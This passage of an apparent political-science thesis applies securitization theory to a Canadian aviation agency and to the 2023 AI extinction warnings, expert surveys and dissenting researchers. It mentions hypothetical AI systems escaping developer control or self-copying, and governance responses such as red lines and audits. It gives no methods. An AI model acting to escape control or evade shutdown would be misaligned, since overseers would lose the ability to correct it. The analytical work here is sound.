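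The experts and the minister, Lawrence Cannon, accepted that terrorism threatened aviation but rejected new powers for the agency. In September 2007 Cannon announced that he would remain responsible for aviation security and that the agency would focus on screening.

The agency made much the same request to a technocratic audience, the office of Canada's Auditor General, which was examining how well the agency was run. The auditors were checking its systems and practices within the existing mandate. They took no position on whether the mandate should be wider, and Salter counts that neutrality as a refusal. It gave the executives nothing, but we can infer little from it about what the auditors thought of the terrorist threat, because the rules of an audit kept them from considering the threat as a reason for new powers.

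In the popular setting, the pressure was in the opposite direction. In 2006 a reporter for the *Journal de Montréal* repeatedly entered restricted areas at Montreal's main airport and got close to aircraft and to carts of meals waiting to be loaded. None of the checkpoints he passed belonged to the agency, but a newspaper editorial demanded an explanation from the agency's chairman as well as the minister, and Cannon called the agency's leaders to Ottawa. A 2005 television programme had also focused on the agency and hardly mentioned Transport Canada, which wrote the rules.

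Salter concludes that the public expected the agency to protect the whole airport, which was more than the law allowed. This is the kind of active audience that Côté found in other studies, since people were demanding more security without waiting for anyone to propose it. But the evidence is thin, because Salter relies on press and television coverage, and angry journalists may not speak for most travellers.

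The scientific audience consisted of academics whom the agency had consulted about risk management. At seminars in Paris and Montreal in 2005, criminologists, sociologists and other specialists warned that methods from fields such as environmental planning did not transfer easily to terrorism, because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. The criminologist Richard Ericson added that such methods could invade privacy and discriminate against some groups. Because no system could guarantee safety, the academics wanted decisions about screening to stay open to political debate. Their position was another attempt at desecuritization, and it persuaded none of the other audiences.

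The agency's request therefore failed even though hardly anyone denied the threat. Balzacq's test accounts for this outcome, because only the minister and his government could widen the mandate. Someone who checked only whether "the audience" accepted the danger would have misjudged the result. Salter's settings help explain the refusals. The minister weighed the proposed powers against the existing division of responsibilities, whereas the auditors would not discuss the mandate.

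Salter was one of the experts the auditors consulted. This gave him a good view of the audit, but it also means he was assessing an audience he had advised. The full audit report is secret, so his published analysis relies on a redacted version.

Balzacq and his co-authors object in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that Salter does not connect the settings, which makes it hard to trace how a policy develops. They prefer Léonard and Kaunert's streams for that purpose. The settings were connected in the Canadian case, where the results of the audit strengthened the argument against a wider mandate in the minister's review. But Salter's scheme does not explain when one audience's judgement will influence another's.

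### Does an actor want a broad audience?

Balzacq wrote in 2005 that "securitizing agents always strive to convince as broad an audience as possible", but Salter doubts this. The Canadian executives aimed their case at a few people who could change their mandate or influence those who could. They made little effort to win over the public, even though the press coverage suggests that many Canadians might have agreed with them.

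The disagreement may depend partly on who is speaking. A prime minister who wants to go to war has to face voters afterwards, and so has good reason to seek wide support. The head of an agency who wants the rules changed may need only one minister, and a public campaign could embarrass that minister. One Canadian agency is enough to show that actors don't always seek a wide audience, but not that most prefer a narrow one.

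Narrow audiences are also easy to overlook. When Balzacq later argued that securitization can happen without an audience's explicit assent, Salter replied that even an obscure security measure needs somebody to approve a budget, amend a regulation or adopt a technology. On this view, routine practices that seem to have no audience may have a technocratic one that meets in private. A researcher who finds no public debate can look for this audience among the people who signed the documents.

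### When the audience has to carry out the policy

In all these cases the securitizing actor wanted approval or at least consent. But a government that already has the authority to act may still need other people to do the work. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the Chinese central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

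These groups matter because China's central government can announce a national goal for AI, but it depends on others to fund projects, build products and do the research. Zeng's later book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), describes the country's AI strategy as mainly a decentralized, bottom-up process.

Vuori had already suggested a definition that covers this case. According to Léonard and Kaunert, he argued in 2008 that the audience depends on the securitization's purpose and must be able to give the actor what the actor seeks. For example, Parliament can give a prime minister authority for a war, and a Chinese city or technology company can give the central government laboratories and engineers.

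According to Zeng, the message draws on China's historical anxieties about technology and the regime's concern for its own security, and great-power rivalry has strengthened the message. Zeng thinks this helps convince people in China, but that a more nationalistic and inward-looking approach could damage the Chinese AI industry and the government's hopes of leading the field.

It is difficult to know what these audiences believe. A local government may invest in AI because it fears foreign rivals, but it may also want central funding or a reputation for loyalty. Its cooperation shows that it accepts the policy, but not whether it believes in the threat. In Canada, by contrast, the minister accepted that the threat was real but refused the policy. Both cases are reasons to treat Salter's second and third questions separately.

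### A grid for 2023

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 speech acts to find out what drives the securitization of AI in the United States and how it affects public policy. Speech acts are good evidence of how people present a threat, but a researcher also needs evidence from each audience to learn who accepted it.

Salter's four audiences and four questions can organise that evidence for the warnings of 2023, with some adjustments. Salter asks whether the securitizing actor received new powers, because the Canadian agency wanted a wider mandate for itself. Most of the people who warned about AI held no public office, so the question has to be whether anyone received new powers. The public and scientists can usually give only moral support for such powers, while political leaders, lawmakers and sometimes officials can grant them.

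The question about the threat should also keep its original wording. Someone who worries that AI will spread false information or destroy jobs has accepted that it is dangerous, but not necessarily that it could cause human extinction.

| Audience | Is AI still debated as ordinary politics? | Does the audience accept the existential threat? | Does it accept the proposed solution? | Does it support or grant new powers? |
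|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular: the general public | How people rank AI against issues such as health care and the economy | Polls that ask specifically about human extinction | Polls on slowing down or regulating AI | Moral support: polls on new laws or agencies, and pressure on politicians |
| Elite: political leaders and lawmakers | Whether they treat AI as a normal matter of growth, jobs and competition | Speeches, hearings and joint declarations that mention extinction or loss of control | The measures they propose, compared with those in the warnings | Formal support: laws, executive orders and budgets |
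| Technocratic: officials and auditors | Whether they handle AI under existing mandates and procedures | The risks they list in guidance, standards and assessments | The tests, reports and rules they write | New duties, staff and legal authority, and how officials use them |
| Scientific: academic and technical experts | Whether they discuss AI risk as one research topic among many | Surveys of researchers, signed statements and published objections | Support for a pause, regulation or more safety research | Moral support: expert advice for or against new controls |

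## To whom were the 2023 warnings addressed, and what did they ask for?

Balzacq's test starts from the speaker's goal, so applying it to the AI warnings of 2023 requires identifying what each speaker asked for. The requests in five of the main texts range from a voluntary pause by a few companies to a worldwide ban that states would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

### Laboratories first, governments second

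In March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

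The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and every major developer would join. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories also asked developers and policymakers to work together on a longer list of reforms, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm.

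The letter asks whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate every job, develop nonhuman minds that might "obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. It never uses the word "extinction". Someone who worried only about jobs could honestly sign it, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer believed AI posed an existential threat.

Company executives were the first audience for this request because they could grant it without a new law, though they are not among Salter's four audiences. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers described their call as specific and said it "addresses a very small pool". They could have written to the companies privately, but an open letter also reached journalists, voters and politicians, who could put pressure on the companies and might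 support a moratorium if the companies refused.

The signatories wrote that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but their main request left the first decision to those leaders. The practical reason for asking the laboratories first is that a company can stop a training run much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the call for a six-month pause before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), quotes him as saying that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause", and asked what the companies would do when the six months were over. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The company's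 conduct alone might suggest that it had accepted the pause, although Altman had rejected the idea.

Not everyone who signed the letter supported its central measure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He was not sure that anyone needed to stop training new systems, but he wanted companies to make a good case for the systems' safety before releasing them.

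### What speakers wanted from governments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article for TIME, also in March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He did not think the laboratories could solve the problem themselves. He wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe but believed that others would carry on if they quit.

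He therefore asked states for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors that companies use for training, track every processor sold, and limit the computing power allowed for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the participating states should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

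Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied in a later note that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it had never signed would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Yudkowsky's article comes closest of the five texts to the plot that the Copenhagen School describes. It has a threat to survival, a point of no return after which humanity would get no second attempt, and a way out that breaks the normal rules. The article reached the readers of a general magazine, but only a coalition of powerful states could do what Yudkowsky asked, and he did not expect them to.

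Altman asked the Senate subcommittee for something much closer to ordinary legislation. Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed:

- an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away;
- safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developers' control;
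- independent audits of whether a model meets those standards.

The subcommittee could not grant any of this alone. A new agency with these powers would need an act of Congress.

Altman said little about what was in danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

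Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a public statement about extinction. Salter would expect a claim to change like this between settings, though one hearing is not enough evidence that Altman softened his language on purpose. Near the end of the hearing, he did tell the senators that they should also discuss the dangers of more capable systems. But his proposal for a licensing agency did not depend on the risk of extinction, and a senator who cared only about election disinformation could support it.

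In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain and has more to do with the conditions that make future harm possible. Yudkowsky described a threat that states had to stop, while Altman described dangers that a regulator could keep under control. Altman's account is closer to risk-based securitization, in which a government manages a security risk through precaution and regulation. Hobson and Corry warn that this milder approach can spread further, because there are always more conditions that might one day lead to harm.

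The scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety also wanted regulation, but stated the danger more plainly than Altman had. Bengio, Russell and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting in October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. FAR AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists informing "intergovernmental processes" among its purposes. The participants' joint statement came out on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park.

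The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives a statement in English and Chinese, signed by 19 people. The signatories wrote that AI systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

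Unlike the other speakers, the scientists gave governments and companies separate tasks. They said governments should require developers to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to submit to independent audits. Governments should also monitor large data centres and define "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators beforehand that their models would not cross these lines. The scientists asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

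### A priority without an addressee

The best-known warning of the year asked for much less. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

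The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement does not specify who should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, or what they should do differently. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do not settle this, since governments deal with pandemics through vaccines and public health agencies and with nuclear war through deterrence and arms control. Balzacq's test cannot identify the audience because the statement gives no specific goal to work back from.

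The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes a different kind of goal. The organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now see that Hinton and Bengio shared the concern. The audience for this purpose included other experts, and the list of names mattered at least as much as the one-sentence statement itself.

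The sentence's vagueness also made a broad coalition possible. Bengio and Russell had called for a pause in March and Altman had rejected it in May, yet all three could sign. They would probably not have agreed on a specific measure. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed, which made him both a speaker and a member of a body that other speakers were trying to persuade.

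Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was more specific in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that "the AI industry and governments around the world" had to confront the risk, and he called for new institutions and for as much international effort as countries had put into preventing nuclear war. But the other signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement, so his remarks do not show what they wanted.

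By the Copenhagen School's definition, this is a weak securitizing move, because it presents an existential threat without calling for emergency measures. It more closely resembles de Wilde's example of Greenpeace, because it asks only for a change of priorities.

### The five warnings compared

| Warning | Speakers | Addressees | What they said was in danger | Measure | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
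| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March | Researchers, technology executives and thousands of others | AI laboratories, then governments | Jobs, public information and human control of civilisation | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, or a moratorium if the laboratories did not arrange one quickly | The laboratories, or governments in the case of a moratorium |
| Yudkowsky's article, TIME, March | One researcher | The magazine's readers and policymakers | Everyone on Earth | A worldwide ban on large training runs, with airstrikes as a last resort | A coalition of powerful states |
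| Altman's testimony, Senate Judiciary Committee, May | The head of OpenAI | A US Senate subcommittee | "The world", in ways he mostly left open | A licensing agency, safety tests and audits | Congress, by passing a law |
| One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety, May | Scientists, company heads and public figures | Nobody in particular | Humanity, by implication | None beyond a "global priority" | Nobody in particular |
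| Dialogue statement, Center for Human-Compatible AI, October | Scientists and policy specialists from China and Western countries | Governments and AI developers | Humanity, in the coming decades | Registration, audits, red lines and more spending on safety | Governments and legislatures, with companies deciding their own budgets |

### Who can accept a claim on behalf of humanity?

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization in 2009 for securitization on a scale above the state, sometimes with all of humanity as the referent object. Claims that humanity is in danger are a problem for any theory that depends on an audience. When a prime minister says that the nation is in danger, its parliament can vote on the response, but humanity has no such institution. The United Nations General Assembly can recommend measures but generally cannot bind states. The Security Council can bind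 them, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

States therefore become the authorising audience for claims about humanity. A warning may concern people everywhere, but a licensing law needs a national legislature to pass it and a treaty needs governments to sign it. Each government will also judge the request by its effects on its own country.

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that agreement among the great powers decides whether macrosecuritization succeeds. If they all treat something as a danger to humanity, they can set up controls that weaker states will find hard to resist. If they treat it as a matter of national security, each will fear that its own restraint would help a rival. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept controls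 on its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Although both governments understood how destructive the weapons were, an arms race followed.

Rivalry between the United States and China appears in several of the warnings. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", and thought that China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Altman wanted controls to protect the world and favoured international standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. But he also gave senators a national reason to be careful with controls. When one asked about the dangers of a new American agency, the first he named was that it might slow the country's industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

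The Ditchley scientists came closer to the agreement that Sears thought necessary. Their Chinese signatories included a former president of the technology company Baidu and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. None of the signatories could commit a government, however, so their statement shows only that scientists from rival powers agreed.

Great-power agreement also matters more for some measures than for others. A worldwide ban would be hard to sustain if either the United States or China refused it, but the pause letter concerned a few companies, and the leading ones were American. Altman told the senators that the United States had enough influence over chip supplies and AI companies to set standards that other countries would have to work with. If he was right, the United States could achieve a good deal before the other great powers agreed.

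### Who would act in humanity's name?

Hobson and Corry doubt that such agreement would necessarily serve everyone. Their article in *Global Policy* responds to a 2020 essay in which Sears proposed "existential security" as a framework for protecting humanity. Sears adapted the Copenhagen School's theory by replacing the state with humanity as the thing to protect. Hobson and Corry reply that this is itself a securitizing move and may help powerful states extend their power.

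Hobson and Corry first object to treating humanity as a single group. People do not contribute equally to global dangers or suffer equally from them, and past governments have used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude people they regarded as savages. Hobson and Corry also expect the strongest states to decide what counts as a threat to humanity and what to do about it, because the world remains divided into unequal states. The result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

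Another objection is to the theory itself. Wæver based it on national security as governments practised it after the Second World War, with sovereign states, enemies and emergency powers. Sears thought the same logic would work at any scale. Hobson and Corry suspect that anyone who applies it to the whole planet will import the old practices, as if a world government existed to carry them out.

Their criticism applies most strongly to Yudkowsky's proposal. A few nuclear-armed allies would decide that a data centre endangered everyone and could then bomb it, even in a country that had never accepted the rule. In the theory's terms, the people living there would belong to the referent object but not to the audience whose agreement counted. Yudkowsky openly defended the use of force, arguing that any law ultimately depends on it and that the alternative was human extinction.

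The criticism applies less to the Ditchley statement, which leaves registration and audits to each government, although the scientists gave special responsibility to "leading AI nations". The criticism is also limited for all five warnings, because waiting to act in humanity's name until everyone has an equal say would leave decisions about AI with the companies and states that already control it. Hobson and Corry identify a danger that any global response should guard against, but they do not show that doing nothing would be fairer.

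### Companies on every side

Securitization theory distinguishes those who raise the alarm, those who judge it and those who cause the danger. In 2023 the leading AI companies belonged to all three groups. Their chief executives signed the extinction statement, others asked the companies to pause or to spend more on safety, and the proposed rules would apply to the systems they were building.

The laboratories were also a source of evidence for the danger. The pause letter cites their acknowledgement of the risks and quotes OpenAI's view that it might become important to slow down at some point, to which the signatories replied, "That point is now."

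Wertman and Kaunert use "positional duality" to describe one body being both speaker and audience. The term does not cover a speaker who is also making the thing it warns about. The closest parallel in the 1998 book is the polluting company, but polluters do not usually ask for emergency measures against pollution.

Senator Dick Durbin told the hearing he could not recall large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". One explanation is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, whereas a law would slow them all. Another is that leading companies can afford licences that small rivals cannot. Marcus warned the senators that rules could "keep out the little players", and Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. Altman said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and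 the few other leading companies, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work.

The testimony does not show which motive mattered more. Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting beside him. But a sincere executive may still prefer rules that suit his company. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the proposed agency, Altman offered to send recommendations, which would have given OpenAI a part in choosing its own regulator.

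This double role makes the companies' acceptance hard to interpret. A legislature that accepts a warning can pass a law, but a company that accepts that its own products might cause a catastrophe can either stop making them or keep making them and ask for regulation. Altman chose the second course, telling Hawley that OpenAI saw no reason not to train another model, though he expected that the company might one day find something that required a pause.

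Governments added to the overlap by treating the companies as partners. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a summary of a session at the Bletchley summit in November, lists ten AI companies alongside the European Union and ten countries, which do not include China. According to the summary, all those listed recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together.

Researchers can still use the theory's roles if they assign them for each request rather than permanently to each organisation. OpenAI was the audience for the pause letter in March and a speaker before the Senate in May, and both times it was also one of the companies the proposed measures would restrain.

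## Did AI scientists accept the warnings?

Many well-known AI researchers signed the warnings of 2023, but not necessarily for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives no probability, so one researcher could sign it expecting AI to kill everyone, and another because even a 1% chance seemed worth preventing. Researchers also chose whether to sign, so the signatures don't show what other researchers thought. Surveys are better evidence of that because they include people who never volunteered an opinion.

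### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

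Each survey respondent saw one of three versions of a question asking how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
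| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The typical answer was low, but opinions varied widely. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the probability at 10% or more. The means were well above the medians because some people gave very high numbers. All three versions combined extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking of a future in which humans survive but lose control.

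### Why the wording mattered

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked the general question, and the 2022 survey had the same gap. This is probably because the question about control describes how the disaster would happen, and people tend to think an event more likely when they can picture it. The doubled median also exaggerates the difference, since people like to answer in round numbers and the means differ by only about three percentage points.

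Framing had larger effects on other questions in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

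The 5% figure shows that most of these researchers would not rule out a catastrophe, but it does not measure the danger. The 1998 book sets no minimum probability for an existential threat, so we cannot use it to decide whether an estimate of 5% counts as accepting one. In Hobson and Corry's terms, the median respondent saw a risk that called for precaution, not a looming threat.

### Had the warnings changed anyone's mind?

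Scientists' estimates of the risk hardly changed from the previous survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They should have risen if the warnings of 2023 had persuaded scientists. The medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years did not change, and the means changed by about one percentage point or less. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48% to 38%.

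The 2022 survey was much smaller and covered only two conferences, although researchers from those conferences gave similar answers to everyone else in 2023. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than respondents in 2022 had, but they did not think powerful AI was more dangerous.

This suggests that the warnings revealed a concern that many researchers already had. The Center for AI Safety had wanted to create common knowledge of that concern, which it could do without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. But more than half of the respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

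### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from researchers invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The question about long-run effects did make that assumption, but the three questions about extinction did not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. But the extinction question that came closest to naming a mechanism produced the highest estimates.

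Several critics suspected that worried people were more likely to reply, especially because AI Impacts had received money from funders concerned about existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists cannot explain the result.

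Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where many critics of the extinction warnings publish. This objection is harder to answer, since the choice of conferences also determines who counts as part of the scientific audience.

### The worry that comes first

A team at University College London asked researchers a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Only about 3% of those who answered the question named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam, who coded most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential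 threat of AI?* that a further 4% named the alignment or control of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a correction to the attention paid to extinction. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. The London survey measured priorities, so it is relevant to the extinction statement, which called for a "global priority" but not one ahead of every other concern about AI.

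The two teams also disagree about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 7.6% of the invited researchers responded, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses in the final analysis.

### Accepting a remedy

The 2023 respondents disagreed about slowing down, and their answers fell well short of endorsing the pause letter. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed.

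They agreed more about research. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but the definition they saw included work on making models easier to interpret, so they could support it without believing that AI might cause extinction. A majority also called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want, very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. On Salter's question about ordinary politics, most treated AI risk as one serious research topic among others.

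Researchers have rarely surveyed scientists about new legal powers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, published in 2025, which found that experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. This is moral support in Balzacq's sense, but it is support for regulation in general, not for a licensing agency or a ban.

More recent evidence suggests that concern has shifted towards AI systems that do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty-five hand-picked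 people cannot represent the whole field, but the split between academics and company researchers suggests that analysts may need to treat scientists as more than one audience.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Unlike the 2023 sentence, this statement names an addressee and a measure, though the measure is meant to make a slowdown possible, not to begin one. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is well above the 35% recorded in 2023, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and did not include stopping as an answer,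 so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Dissent about what AI can do

Some scientists opposed the warnings openly. In the theory's terms they were attempting desecuritization.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts his view that the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments the two men made in separate podcast interviews.

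LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures developing alside it. For example, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block messages from a system built to manipulate people, as a spam filter would. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. His argument removes the point of no return from the securitizing plot, and with it the need for emergency measures, because people could correct each failure before the next one.

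Yampolskiy rejects that step. He argues that people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction, so engineers would have to control a self-modifying system indefinitely without a single serious mistake. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. New evidence could in principle settle such questions, though Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion between opposing experts had produced little agreement.

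### Dissent about what matters now

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had criticised large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The pause letter cited their paper, but they responded with a joint statement objecting that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers. They wanted attention paid to the harms companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

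*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the wider dispute. Critics of the extinction warnings said that the warnings drew money and regulators' attention away from present harms, which fall mostly on minorities, and that their probabilities for catastrophes lacked evidence. People worried about extinction replied that their critics had no sound argument for dismissing the danger, since nobody knew how to ensure that a very capable AI would pursue goals compatible with human ones. Some also denied that their cause was taking resources from work on present harms. Researchers have since tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms.

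LeCun's argument leaves most of the work to engineers, whereas Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors wanted governments to regulate companies more strictly, even though they rejected the claim that there was an emergency. Bristow and colleagues point out that people on both sides support many of the same policies, and that the division into two camps is partly a stereotype. The 2023 survey supports this. About 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so more than two in five must have held both views.

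### What a divided audience could supply

Because scientists disagreed, politicians could choose an expert who suited them. One could cite Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and another could cite LeCun, who rejected the warnings and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. The scientific audience could not give united moral support to a pause or a ban.

Uncertain guesses about the risk of extinction could still give governments a reason to investigate. AI Impacts notes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even uncertain guesses were enough to disprove this. Someone who thought the risk was 5% and someone who thought it was zero could both support a careful review of the evidence.

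The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on AI safety. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Bengio signed the 2023 warnings, but as chair of the report he now has to represent colleagues who disagree with him. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The experts therefore assess the threat and leave the remedy to governments, whereas signing the pause letter meant endorsing both a view of the threat and a remedy.

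The 2026 edition finds that AI capabilities have continued to improve. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it also finds that existing safety practices are insufficient and that a risk of losing control remains. The report describes research as divided about how far automation will go. It notes early signs of falling demand for entry-level workers in creative professions, but not of falling employment overall.

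Experts also disagree about whether automated research could greatly speed up AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked forecasters whether, in the next few years, six years of progress could happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalists gave 8%. LeCun and Yampolskiy have a similar disagreement about speed. The experts agree that a risk exists but disagree about whether progress will be fast enough to make it urgent.

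Individual scientists have continued to issue warnings. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

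## Did the public accept the warnings?

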